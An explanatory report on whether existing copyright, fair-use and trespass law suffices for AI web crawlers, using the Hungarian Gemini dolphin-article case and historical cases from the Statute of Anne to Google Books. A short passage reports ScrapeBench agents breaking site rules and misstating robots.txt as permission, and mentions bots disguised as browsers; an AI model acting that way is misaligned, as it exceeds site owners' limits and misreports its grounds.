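# AI crawlers and the law: whether courts applying old copyright and property rules are enough, or new statutes are needed

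## What AI crawlers do and which laws they meet

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies what it finds. The copying is called "scraping". Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s to build their indexes. AI companies now run them too, partly to collect text, images and code to train their models, and partly to look things up when someone asks a chatbot a question. Many website owners object, and some have sued, mostly under copyright, property and contract law that is much older than the technology. Some legislatures have written new rules, and others are considering them. Lawyers and lawmakers disagree about whether the older law is enough.

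"Scraping" covers several different acts. A company may copy pages in bulk to train a model, fetch a page when a user asks about it (retrieval), or show some of it to that user (output). These uses involve different copies and different costs, so a rule that suits one can easily be wrong for another.

### One article, three uses

On 21 July 2023 the Hungarian regional news site Balaton Környéke published a 579-word article about Kozsó, a pop singer who wanted to introduce dolphins to Lake Balaton. Its publisher, Like Company, asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary, got a detailed one, and sued Google. Bonadio, Frosio and colleagues (2026) describe the facts of the case and the technology involved in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*. Google funded their study and they mostly agree with Google on the law, but their account of the technology is useful even to readers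 who disagree.

Suppose first that a company wants the article to train a model. A crawler copies the page, along with a vast number of others, to the company's storage. Software removes duplicates and damaged files and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. So the article exists at least twice at this stage, in the collected data set and in the short-lived copies that the training software makes as it runs. Nothing in the process forces the company to delete the data set.

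It is harder to say what remains in the finished model. According to Bonadio and colleagues, it holds statistical patterns, not a copy that anyone could open. They accept, though, that models memorise some texts, mainly ones that appear many times in the data, such as famous poems and song lyrics. A model is unlikely to memorise a regional story about dolphins.

The publisher loses no readers on the day of the copying, but it may lose a licence fee. Such fees exist, and Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023 in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. They write for Cloudflare, a network company that carries over a fifth of the web and sells tools for controlling bots. It is hard to say what the fee for one article should be, because a single article adds almost nothing to a model trained on billions or trillions of tokens,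 even though all the articles together add a great deal.

The version of Gemini in the Hungarian case had a training cut-off of February 2023, five months before the dolphin story appeared, so it cannot have learned the story in training. It most likely produced the summary through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user types a question, software searches an index or loads the page itself, picks the relevant passages, and puts them into the model's context window, its working memory for that conversation. The model then writes its answer from those passages and from what it learned in training.

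A copy in an index may last much longer than the temporary copy in a context window. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler slightly different facts, then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. They could tell from the facts in the answers which crawler had collected them. Ten chatbots returned material collected by a search engine's crawler, and in many cases the search engine belonged to another company. The researchers then took the sites offline and, in a separate test, disallowed all crawlers in robots.txt. Twelve chatbots kept returning the content in both tests, so withdrawing a page does not remove the copies already made. The results don't prove that anyone disobeyed robots.txt, because the copying happened before the crawlers were disallowed.

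Every fetch also uses the website's server. A popular page costs little to serve because a copy is usually stored close to the reader. Crawlers also request pages that few people open. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that these requests are much more expensive because they more often travel to the core data centre. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reports that bots of all kinds, including training crawlers, make up 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. According to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), the foundation reported in October 2026 that agents it links to OpenAI had made millions of automated requests, and suggested that these may have contributed to a partial failure of one of its query services in May.

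The next stage is the output, the text on the user's screen. It can range from a word-for-word passage to a paraphrase that shares only the facts, and it stays in the user's chat history. At this stage the publisher loses the user's visit and the advertising income from it. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* measures this loss by the number of pages a company's bots crawl for each page that a user clicks through to. TechnologyChecker reports, from Cloudflare's data, that in the third quarter of 2026 this ratio was 4.9 for Google, 309 for OpenAI, 988 for Anthropic and 1,083 for Perplexity, an AI search company. One quarter earlier, Anthropic's ratio was 5,143 and Perplexity's was 153. Ratios that change this much are weak evidence about any single company, but the gap between Google and the AI companies is too wide to be noise.

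TollBit (2026), which sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, similarly found that across publishers without licensing deals, the share of users who clicked through from AI platforms fell from 0.8% to 0.27% in the second half of 2025. Neither measure shows how many of those users would have opened the article without the chatbot's summary, which a court would want to know.

### How much crawling there is

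The most quoted figure, that bots made 57.5% of web page requests on Cloudflare's network in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), is also the least informative, because "bots" includes every automated visitor. For 2025 as a whole, Cloudflare put Google's main crawler, which serves both search and AI, at 4.5% of page requests, and all other AI bots together at 4.2%. TollBit instead counts visits to its customers' sites. It found one AI visit for every 31 human ones, or roughly 3%, in the last quarter of 2025, according to Digiday, up from one in 200 at the start of that year, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. Although there is no standard method of counting, these figures show that AI crawling was still a small share of traffic at the end of 2025 but was growing very fast.

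The purposes of AI crawling vary by site. Weiss and colleagues report that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025, while crawlers that mix purposes accounted for over 36%. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026*, which uses data from the same network, shows that crawling for search and for live user requests made up 11.92% of AI crawler requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3.14% a year earlier. On the sites of TollBit's customers, which are largely publishers, training crawls fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025 while retrieval bots rose by around 33%, probably because people ask chatbots to look up news. Retrieval may therefore already be the more pressing dispute for newspapers, even though training dominates crawling across the web as a whole.

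### What robots.txt can and cannot do

Website owners mostly state their wishes in robots.txt, a text file at the root of a site that tells crawlers by name which pages they should not visit. The convention dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022. Nothing technical stops a crawler from ignoring the file. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor, describes robots.txt as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system".

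The file also has no instruction that allows a page to be indexed but not used for training. An owner can make that distinction only if the company uses a separate crawler for each purpose. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training material, OAI-SearchBot to build a search index, and ChatGPT-User to load pages when a user asks. Google's crawler combines search with AI uses, so an owner who blocks it entirely also leaves the search engine that sends publishers most of their readers.

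Fewer sites block AI crawlers than the public debate might suggest. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) looked for robots.txt files on 10,000 of the most popular sites and could read 6,368 of them. Of those, 16.8% blocked GPTBot and 6.7% blocked OAI-SearchBot. The index first reported 25.2% for GPTBot because it had counted sites that refused to provide the file as blocking every crawler. Under the robots.txt standard, such a refusal means that no restriction applies. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

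TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.26% of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, rising to 30% by the fourth quarter. For the first half of 2026, TollBit reported that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed pages on European sites. This last figure is not comparable with the earlier ones because it covers one region and one type of bot, and apparently counts fetchers rather than requests. All such counts also miss disguised bots. Seiden and colleagues found that six of the 18 chatbots they studied obtained content through visitors that looked like ordinary browsers.

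TollBit counts every request for a page closed by robots.txt as a bypass, whatever the operator says, so some of the bypasses it counts reflect disagreement about what the file covers. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person asked for the page, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. Perplexity and Google take the same position on their own fetchers, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file. The convention works tolerably for training but badly for retrieval. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, whose work Patringenaru describes, found that most of the big companies' AI crawlers respect robots.txt and most AI assistant crawlers do not.

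### The laws that may apply

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to make or permit copies (the reproduction right) and to offer the work to the public. It protects the wording of the dolphin story but not the facts, so anyone may report that Kozsó wants dolphins in the lake. All three uses can raise a copyright question, but the claim against a summary in new words is much weaker than the claim against a stored copy of the full text. The European Union also gives press publishers a separate right over online uses of their publications.

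No country treats every copy as an infringement. In the United States the main defence is fair use, a doctrine that judges developed and Congress later wrote into section 107 of the Copyright Act. It tells a court to weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copied work, for instance whether it is factual or imaginative;
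3. the amount taken, and how important that part is to the whole work;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

The statute does not specify how much weight each factor gets. In the dolphin case, the factors would conflict. A training set includes the entire article but shows none of it to the public, while a chatbot's summary may use very little of the wording and still lose the publisher a reader.

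EU law and many national laws instead use a closed list of exceptions. The legislature lists the permitted uses, and a judge decides whether the copying fits one of them. Copying that fits none is infringement, even if it is harmless. In Hungary, for example, Google denies that it copied anything, but it also relies on two exceptions, one for text and data mining (analysing works by computer) and one for certain temporary copies. It does not ask the court to weigh whether the use was fair overall.

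Other bodies of law deal more with how the crawler got in and what it did there than with the text. The old common-law wrong of trespass to chattels covers interference with someone else's movable property, such as a server. The heavy load on Wikimedia's servers is this kind of harm, even where anyone is free to copy the pages. But fetching a single valuable article puts almost no load on a server.

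Site owners can also try to restrict crawlers by contract, through their terms of service. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers versus bots*, reports that Candr Media, which publishes the site Trusted Reviews, was among the first to adopt "search-only" terms. It is hard to say whether a program that never clicked "I agree" has accepted such terms. AI agents also read them badly. When agents in the *ScrapeBench* (2026) tests broke a site's rules and gave a reason, in 69.7% of cases they disregarded the terms and said that robots.txt allowed the scraping.

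Computer-access laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punish entry to a computer without authorisation. Legislators wrote them with hackers in mind, and they are hard to apply to a page that anyone can open. Rules against breaking digital locks, which the United States adopted in 1998, forbid getting around technical measures, such as passwords, that control access to copyrighted works. Courts will have to decide whether robots.txt could count as such a measure. Newer tools look more like locks. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and live fetchers from pages with advertisements on websites that newly join its network.

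### What courts and legislatures can each do

A court decides one dispute, after the event, by applying existing rules. It can award money to one party and order the other to stop. What it learns depends on who sues and over what. The Hungarian court asked the EU's highest court whether training counts as reproduction, but according to Bonadio and colleagues, Google had not trained that version of Gemini on the disputed article.

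A legislature can impose a duty on every crawler at once, set a price, or create an agency to enforce the rules, all without waiting for a dispute. A bill before the US Congress, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, would require bots to disclose their identity and the intended use of the content, and would let the Federal Trade Commission seek up to $53,000 per violation (Stan, 2026, *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*). A legislature could also create a compulsory licence, which lets anyone use a work without permission in return for a payment that the law sets. But a legislature has to guess how crawling will change. Search and live fetching nearly quadrupled their share of AI crawling in a year, and a statute that dealt only with training would not have covered either use.

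The division of work between courts and legislatures also varies between legal traditions. In common-law systems, such as the English and American, court decisions are a source of law, and a higher court's ruling sets a precedent that lower courts must follow in later cases. In civil-law systems, such as the German, French and Japanese, the main source is the statute, a law passed by a legislature, often as part of a comprehensive code. Judgments in principle interpret the statute without adding to it. The contrast can easily be overstated, because copyright is statutory in both traditions and the American statute on fair use leaves most of the decision to judges.

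Training happens in bulk, and publishers can't see it. Retrieval uses the publisher's server each time a user asks a question, and anyone can compare the output with the original. Which of these legal tools fits each use?

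## Where copying, fair use and trespass came from, and where AI strains them

The rules on copying, fair use and trespass predate radio, and the people who made them were thinking of printers, playwrights and men who carried off other people's goods. Old rules can still work well, but each of these has its own measure of harm, and harm from AI does not always fit that measure.

### The right to print copies

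In December 1709 a group of booksellers complained to the House of Commons that rivals were reprinting their books without consent and ruining them. Parliament responded in 1710 with the Statute of Anne, the world's first copyright act. *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710* (Deazley, 2008) describes how the bill began as an attempt to secure the "undoubted property" of authors and those who bought from them, with no time limit. The Commons removed that language. The final act gave the author, or whoever had bought the work, the sole right to print it for 21 years if it was already in print. New books were protected for 14 years, and for another 14 if the author was still alive.

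Deazley reads the Statute of Anne as a bargain between author, bookseller and reading public. One purpose given in its preamble, which The History of Copyright reproduces in *The Statute of Anne, 1710*, was to encourage "Learned Men to Compose and Write useful Books". The act also served the public by controlling book prices and requiring nine copies of each book for libraries.

Parliament never defined "copies" or "property". It hardly needed to for printed books, because printers printed editions to sell them, and each pirated copy meant roughly one sale the owner might have made.

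The London booksellers still wanted a right that never expired, and argued that one existed at common law, independently of the statute. In 1769 the Court of King's Bench agreed, in a case about *The Seasons*, a poem by James Thomson, who had died in 1748. After the Scottish bookseller Alexander Donaldson printed the same poem, a court permanently banned him from doing so. He appealed to the House of Lords, then the highest court, which lifted the ban in 1774. Lord Camden told the judges that their business was to say "how the law stands, not how it ought to be". People who don't trust judges to settle AI disputes could make the same argument today.

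Historians disagree about what *Donaldson v Becket* decided. The usual account is that authors had a common-law right and the statute of 1710 ended it. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Donaldson v. Becket (1774)*, argues that the Lords denied that the right had ever existed, against the advice of most of the judges they consulted. By his count, seven of the eleven judges accepted the right and six thought it had survived the statute, though contemporary reports recorded the vote incorrectly. On either reading, copyright in a published book now depended on statute and lasted only for the term Parliament set.

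When a company trains AI on copied text, the number of copies no longer indicates how many sales the publisher lost. The company may hold only a few copies of the dolphin article, which no one reads or buys. One copy used to train a chatbot with a hundred million users counts the same as one used in an abandoned experiment, so a judge can easily find that copying took place but learn almost nothing from that about the harm. Treating every such copy as infringement would forbid copying even when no one loses a sale, but allowing them all because no one reads them would also deny the publisher a claim to a licence fee. A copy in a retrieval index is somewhat closer to a pirated edition, since users read an answer based on it and may skip the publisher's page.

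### The author's personal right

French law reached a similar right by a different argument. In July 1791 Isaac Le Chapelier, a deputy in the revolutionary National Assembly, reported on a quarrel between playwrights and theatres. *Décret, présenté par M. Le Chapelier au nom du comité de Constitution* recounts the theatres' claim that buying a printed copy of a play entitled them to perform it without paying. In an earlier report that year, Le Chapelier had called a writer's work the most sacred and most personal of all properties, though the law still limited how long the right lasted, as Rideau notes in *Commentary on Le Chapelier's report*.

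The French decree of 19 July 1793 extended protection to writings of all kinds, music and pictures, for the author's life plus ten years. It has seven articles, and the Convention passed it with no substantial debate on record, according to Rideau's *Commentary on the French Literary and Artistic Property Act (1793)* (2023). From the 1820s judges also used it to protect authors' non-financial interests, starting with the right to decide whether to publish. In 1902 France's highest court relied on it to recognise moral rights, which protect the author's personal connection to the work.

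The familiar contrast between French and Anglo-American copyright is too simple. As Ginsburg (1990) describes it in *A Tale of Two Copyrights*, French law protects the author as a creator, while English and American law gives authors only as much control as they need to keep writing. But Pfister, in *Author and Work in the French Print Privileges System*, cites Ginsburg's point that Le Chapelier put the public domain at the centre and treated the author's right as an exception to it.

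Ten countries, including France and Britain, signed the *Berne Convention, 1886*, and each agreed to treat the others' authors like its own. The original text contained no moral rights, but a later revision gave authors the right to claim authorship of their work and to object to changes that harm their honour or reputation. The *Year book of motion pictures* (1930) prints the revised wording.

The 1886 text also has an opt-out for newspapers. Under Article 7, anyone in another member country could reprint an article unless its author or publisher had expressly forbidden it. A periodical could forbid reprinting with a general notice at the front of each issue, much as a website now uses robots.txt. No notice could prevent the reprinting of news of the day or political discussion. An editor copying from a newspaper had the issue in hand and could see the notice, an advantage over robots.txt,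 which a company that buys or downloads a ready-made data set may never see.

A personal right requires an identifiable person and an identifiable work. If a theatre cuts the last act, the playwright can name the play, the theatre and the change. Training spreads each text's influence over a huge set of numbers, so the writer has no altered version to object to and there is no obvious place for a name. A novelist may feel that imitation of her style by a model takes more from her than piracy could, but the decree protected works, not styles. The right is easier to apply to retrieval, too. A chatbot can name its source, and if it attributes a garbled summary to a named reporter, the reporter has a complaint that a nineteenth-century French judge would have understood.

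### Fair use and Washington's letters

American courts trace fair use to a dispute over George Washington's letters. Jared Sparks had published Washington's writings in twelve volumes totaling 6,763 pages. In 1840 Charles Upham published a two-volume life of Washington for school libraries, told as far as possible in Washington's own words. A court official compared the books and found that 353 of Upham's 866 pages matched Sparks's text. Sparks had been the first to publish the material on 319 of those pages. Upham's side argued that an author may select from and abridge another's book in order to write a new one.

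Justice Joseph Story decided *Folsom et al. v. Marsh et al* in 1841, in the Circuit Court, D. Massachusetts. He wrote that a reviewer may quote at length in order to criticise, but may not take so much that the review replaces the book. For cases between those extremes, he told courts to consider the nature and purpose of the selection, the amount and value of the material, and how far the use might hurt sales or "supersede the objects" of the original. That list resembles the modern statutory factors. Upham lost because the letters gave his book its "essential value". Story regretted the effect on school libraries but permanently banned the book so far as it contained the 319 letters.

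Both sides of the AI dispute can find support in Story's opinion. He accepted that material may be "fused" into a new work until no one can distinguish it, and that this need not be piracy if the new work has other obvious purposes. An AI company could describe training in much the same way. But Story also quoted an English judge, Lord Ellenborough, who said that an encyclopedia "must not be allowed to sweep up all modern works", since that would break down literary property altogether.

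Story's test compares two books. He could ask whether a reader who bought Upham's would skip Sparks's. A model trained on ten thousand biographies probably replaces none of them in particular, but it may make new biographies so cheap to produce that all of them sell worse. Every biographer who sues then faces the difficulty that the model would have been almost exactly as good without her book. Story came close to this problem when he wrote that if these defendants could take 319 letters, another bookseller could take 500 and a third 1,000, until nothing was left of the copyright. But he was describing repeated takings from the same work, whereas training takes from a great many works at once. In 2025 two federal judges in California disagreed about whether harm to a whole market counts.

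The test suits retrieval much better. Story had in mind questions like whether a chatbot's summary supersedes an article, and click-through figures are direct evidence on that question. But the publisher would have had a weaker case in 1841, when an abridgment was lawful if it involved real condensation and "intellectual labor and judgment", and not just "the facile use of the scissors". A Gemini summary certainly condenses, but courts then had no need to decide whether a machine can exercise judgment. American courts later narrowed the abridgment rule and finally dropped it, according to *Commentary on Folsom v. Marsh (1841)* (Bracha, 2008).

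### Ideas, facts and a system of book-keeping

In 1859 Charles Selden registered the copyright in a book that explained a new bookkeeping system. The system arranged columns to show the business of a day, a week or a month on one page or two facing pages, and the book included blank forms for using it. A man named Baker later sold account books that followed much the same plan but had different columns and headings. After Selden's death his side sued, arguing that no one could use the system without copying the forms.

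The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Baker v Selden* (1879), reprinted by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Selden's copyright covered his explanation of the system but did not stop anyone from using the system itself. Justice Bradley gave the example of a doctor who publishes the recipe for a medicine. The doctor can stop others from printing his book, but not from making the medicine. For that he needs a patent, which the Patent Office grants only after examining his claim. If copyright covered methods, anyone could have gained a monopoly over a method, old or new, by writing it down.

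AI companies can argue that a model learns the equivalent of Selden's system: how sentences fit together, what double entry is, where Lake Balaton lies. This seems right for most of what a finished model contains. The copies a company makes while building the model are harder to defend. Baker took the system without reproducing Selden's explanation, whereas a crawler reproduces the entire page to get the parts that copyright doesn't protect. Bradley's opinion offers some help, because he let the public copy forms that no one could avoid copying when using the system, calling them "necessary incidents to the art". But those forms were ruled lines and headings, and he allowed people to copy them only to practise the art, not to publish another book about it.

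Bradley also left out works "addressed to the taste", such as ornamental designs, because "their form is their essence", and he compared them to a poet's lines. A lyric has little system that someone could take without also taking the words. Because a model is trained to predict the exact next token, it learns ideas through their expression. A model that can write a competent sonnet has learned a form that belongs to everyone, but if it can recite a recent song, it has kept the expression as well. The same set of numbers produces both results, and no one can open the model and separate idea from expression as Bradley could with a book and a blank ledger in front of him.

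### Trespass to chattels

Trespass began as a remedy against violence. The medieval writ, the document that started a lawsuit, alleged that the defendant had acted "with force and arms" and against the king's peace. It was used for assaults, land and movable goods, as the Ames Foundation's *English Legal History* shows. For goods, the plaintiff complained that someone had taken them by force and carried them away, according to Putney's *History Of The Law Of Torts*. *The History of Trover* (1898) adds that the trespasser had to be treating the goods as his own, so a person who wrongly seized them only as security for a debt did not commit this wrong.

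The modern American definition is wider. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, covers anyone who intentionally dispossesses another of a chattel, or uses or meddles with it. For use or meddling alone, the owner generally has to prove actual harm, as the Internet Law Treatise explains in *Trespass to Chattels*. In an example from LawShelf's *Trespass to Chattels*, Hugh owes nothing if he takes Larry's magazine, reads it and returns it in the same condition, but he is liable if he steals it, even if Larry had finished with it.

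A crawler is in roughly Hugh's position, except that it copies the magazine before giving it back. The server keeps running, and the next visitor can still read the page. Trespass to chattels fits a load as heavy as Wikimedia's, but an operator can avoid liability by crawling more slowly and still copy every page. The publisher mostly cares about losing readers, which harms its business rather than its server. American courts began applying the tort to electronic signals in the 1990s, but that change concerned what counts as touching a chattel, not what counts as harming it.

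### How far the concepts had already stretched

A lawyer could accept all of these mismatches without worrying, because every one of the concepts has changed since it was introduced. The Berne Convention of 1886 treated translation as a separate right that lasted ten years. Le Droit d'Auteur's *Vœux émis par le Congrès* records that by 1890 a congress on the convention had resolved that translating a work is reproducing it, so the reproduction right must include translation. French judges had to apply the decree of 1793, which stayed in use until 1957, to telegraphed news and photographs, and they asked whether the work bore the imprint of its author's personality, a test that appears nowhere in the decree's seven articles.

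The meaning of *Folsom* also changed. Bracha points out that Story's decision expanded copyright. Before then the law mostly protected a text against open or thinly disguised reprinting. Story's approach made any use of a work potentially infringing unless it was fair, which turned a right to print into something closer to control of the work's market value. Courts rarely cited the case on fair use for more than a century, and the Supreme Court did not name it as the foundation of the doctrine until 1994. The legal status of newspapers changed just as much. In 1879 Bradley still quoted, with approval, an earlier ruling that a newspaper was too "fluctuating and fugitive" to count as science and earn copyright.

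Vague wording probably helped early copyright laws last. The decree of 1793 protected "any production of the mind or of genius", which left room for inventions that no one had foreseen. Detailed provisions often aged worse. The Statute of Anne tried to help authors whose books the booksellers' guild refused to register, but a careless amendment gave the remedy to the clerk who had refused them, and the mistake stayed in the law until 1842. The Berne delegates declared that instruments for mechanically reproducing tunes did not infringe musical copyright, a concession that was harmless only while such instruments were a novelty.

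Still, the concepts that survived are a biased sample. The perpetual common-law copyright and the freedom to abridge were general ideas too, and both are gone. Stretching old concepts was also slow. It took 64 years of argument to establish that copyright expired at the time limits set in the Statute of Anne. The losers did not always accept the courts' answer, either. The London booksellers went back to Parliament within a week of *Donaldson*, and their bill passed the Commons but stalled in the Lords. A year later, Parliament took little over a month to grant Oxford and Cambridge a perpetual copyright in books that authors had given them.

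In most of the earlier cases, a judge could compare the disputed work, such as a translation, a photograph or a telegraphed news report, with an original. A judge can do the same with a chatbot's answer about dolphins in Lake Balaton, so applying the old rules to retrieval looks like another extension of the kind courts have made before. A trained model is different, because the claimant usually cannot show which part of it came from her work.

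## The piano roll, the tape recorder and the book scanner: who answered earlier machines

In 1908 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a player-piano roll, which records a song as holes in paper that almost nobody can read, was a copy of the song. This was one of several disputes in which a new copying machine reached the courts before any legislature had dealt with it. Their outcomes are some guide to what courts and legislatures might do about AI.

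### Piano rolls

The White-Smith Music Publishing Company owned the copyright in two songs by Adam Geibel, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". The Apollo Company sold player pianos and rolls of both songs. As a roll moved over a row of ducts, its holes let in air, and the air pressure sounded the notes. In his opinion for the Court in *White-Smith v Apollo*, Justice Day noted that Americans had at least 70,000 player pianos in 1902 and that manufacturers made at least a million rolls that year.

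The publisher argued that copyright protected the composer's sequence of notes in any form that brought it to the ear. Apollo replied that the statute protected only a physical thing, the sheet music, against duplication. The Court agreed with Apollo. Day defined a copy of a composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation", and most of the evidence suggested that even people who made rolls for a living could not read them. The rest of the statute also seemed to assume printed music; an infringer, for instance, had to pay a dollar for every sheet found in his possession. Lower courts had been ruling for the roll makers since 1888, and Congress had repeatedly amended the copyright law without correcting them.

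Day accepted that the manufacturers might be using music without paying for it, but he thought this was a matter for Congress. Justice Holmes reluctantly agreed with the result. He wrote that, in principle, anything that mechanically reproduces the composer's sequence of sounds ought to count as a copy, and that Congress should widen the statute if it was too narrow. Day's definition of a copy would help AI companies today, since no one can read a song in a model's numbers either, but it is no longer the law, because the Copyright Act of 1976 also covers copies that people can perceive only with a machine.

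Congress was considering mechanical reproduction of music well before the Supreme Court ruled on it. The first bills, in May 1906, would have given composers full control over it, according to the law professor Harry Henn's study for the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960). At the hearings that June, the composers John Philip Sousa and Victor Herbert complained that manufacturers were using their work without paying. The committees later put off a decision until the Court had ruled, and the Court then referred the problem back to Congress. The U.S. Copyright Office dates the ruling to 24 February 1908 and the new Copyright Act to 4 March 1909.

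The roll makers mainly feared a rival called Aeolian, which had signed exclusive long-term contracts with more than 80 leading music publishers and had agreed in return to take the test case to the Supreme Court. If Congress gave composers full control, Aeolian might become the only company legally able to make rolls of much of the new music. The other manufacturers therefore told Congress they would agree to pay composers if every manufacturer could use the music on the same terms. White-Smith's treasurer said these manufacturers had greatly exaggerated the danger, but Aeolian never came to the hearings to answer them.

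The act of 1909 created a compulsory licence. A composer could still refuse to let anyone record a song mechanically, but once they had allowed one recording, anyone else could make another by paying two cents for each roll or record. Two cents was then about 5% of the manufacturer's price. Earlier bills had proposed 10% of the retail price, and royalty stamps for manufacturers to stick on every roll.

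The licence gave composers an income that the Court had denied them, and it let Aeolian's rivals stay in business. But it covered only music published after 1 July 1909, so White-Smith got nothing from it for "Kentucky Babe". The fixed price also became outdated, and was still two cents when the committee printed Henn's study half a century later.

### Tape recorders

German courts had to deal with the tape recorder, which people used at home. Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright scholar, describes the dispute in a chapter of Sherman and Wiseman's *Copyright and the Challenge of the New* (2012). In the early 1950s the electronics company Grundig advertised its tape recorder as ideal for recording favourite tunes from the radio. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers in Germany, wanted every recorder owner to buy a licence. Two manufacturers agreed to pay GEMA 1% of the production value of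 each machine instead. Grundig refused, and its side pointed out that the Copyright Act of 1901 expressly allowed copying for personal use.

Grundig had a good case on the wording of the act, but the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled against it in May 1955. The judges reasoned that no legislator in 1901 could have imagined people with no technical skill making near-perfect recordings at home, so the purpose of the exception mattered more than its wording. From its history, they concluded that the exception was mainly meant to let poor musicians copy sheet music by hand. They also held that an author has a natural right to fair payment for every use of a work, in public or at home. When Grundig's side objected that no one could enforce such a right against private users, the judges answered that "the existence of a right cannot depend upon the degree of its enforceability".

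The income from the right depended on enforcement. By the mid-1960s Germans had bought about three million tape recorders, but only about 5,000 owners had taken out GEMA's licence, which cost ten and later twelve marks a year. GEMA asked for a court order that would have made dealers report who bought the machines. One commentator compared the plan to an East German rule for people buying television sets. The Federal Court refused the order in 1964, mainly because the constitution protects the privacy of the home, but the judges suggested that GEMA might ask the manufacturers for a single payment per machine.

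The legislature took up the idea. A government draft of 1962 would have charged the owners of recorders, which would have left GEMA with the same problem. The Copyright Act of September 1965 instead allowed home taping and made manufacturers and importers pay a levy of up to 5% of the factory price. The levy brought in about four million marks in its first year and six times as much in 1978. Hugenholtz points out that GEMA's earlier deals with manufacturers already worked in much the same way as the levy, although many people credit the Federal Court with inventing it.

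The levy was crude. People who used a recorder only for dictation, or to tape birdsong, paid as much as people who copied records every evening. The legislature accepted this because it thought nearly every recorder would eventually be used to copy some protected music.

### Video recorders

The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result on similar facts in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Universal and Disney had sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, a home video recorder. Surveys by both sides found that most owners used it mainly for "time-shifting", which meant recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. In 1981 an appeals court ruled for the studios and suggested that Sony might pay a continuing royalty under a compulsory licence created by the courts.

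The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four, ruling that time-shifting at home was fair use and that Sony could keep selling a machine with so many lawful uses. The majority held that when a use is private and non-commercial, the copyright owner has to show that some future harm is likely. The studios admitted that they had suffered no harm so far, and their experts conceded that time-shifting alone would do "not a great deal of harm". The studios were most troubled that they had lost control over their programmes.

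The German and American judges both recognized that the legislature had never considered the machine at issue. The German judges read the old exception narrowly so that authors would be paid. Justice Stevens, who wrote the American majority opinion, concluded that judges should be cautious about enlarging a right that exists only by statute, and wrote that it was "not our job to apply laws that have not yet been written". The two courts disagreed about what copyright is. A gap in the statute is a reason to extend protection if authors have a natural right to payment, but it leaves people free to copy if copyright is a limited grant from Congress for the public's benefit.

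Congress never put a levy on home video recorders. In 1992 it adopted one for digital audio recording, but few consumers bought the type of tape it covered, so the levy raised little money.

### Book scanning

In 2004 Google announced agreements with research libraries to scan their collections. By 2011 it had scanned more than 12 million books, including millions still in copyright, without asking the copyright owners. People could search the text and see short excerpts, called snippets. Authors and publishers sued in 2005, and in 2008 the parties proposed a settlement. Google could sell access to whole out-of-print books unless the copyright owners objected, and would pay the owners 63% of the revenue. It would also pay at least $60 for each book it had already scanned if the copyright owner made a valid claim.

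A settlement that binds a whole class of people needs a judge's approval, which Denny Chin (2011) refused in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*. The court had received about 500 submissions, most of them opposed to the settlement, and some 6,800 class members had opted out. Chin was especially concerned about orphan works, books whose owners no one can find. Owners who did not respond to the settlement would have licensed their books to Google by default. One objector described *Dust and Snow*, a memoir her grandfather self-published in 1988. His three daughters inherited the copyright, but she expected Google to fail to trace the publisher and treat the book as an orphan.

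Chin wrote that Congress, rather than "private, self-interested parties", should decide who looks after orphan books and on what terms. Congress had considered orphan-works bills in 2006 and 2008 and passed neither. He also objected that the lawsuit concerned search and snippets, while the settlement covered the sale of entire books. The settlement would have rewarded Google for copying without permission when its competitors had asked for it. James Grimmelmann (2011), in *Google Books Issues Require Legislative Copyright Reform, Not a Class-Action Settlement*, also called for legislation.

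Congress did not act, and the parties went back to arguing about fair use. In 2013 Chin ruled that the scanning and the snippets were fair use, and in October 2015 the federal appeals court in New York agreed, in *Authors Guild v Google*. The judges recognised that Google was a business and had copied entire books. But they thought that a tool for finding which books contain a term served a very different purpose from the books themselves, and that the snippets were too short and scattered to replace them.

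The authors therefore got nothing for the scanning, although the settlement that Chin rejected would have paid them. Google never got the right to sell the orphan books. Chin had been less troubled by the settlement's payments for past copying. A class settlement can make such payments, as Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors did, but it is a poor way to license future copying on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

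### How long the answers took

| Machine | From the first ruling or lawsuit to the last answer | Highest court ruling | New statute | Who was paid for the copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano rolls, US | 1888–1909 (21 years) | Not a copy (1908) | Compulsory licence (1909) | Owners of new music |
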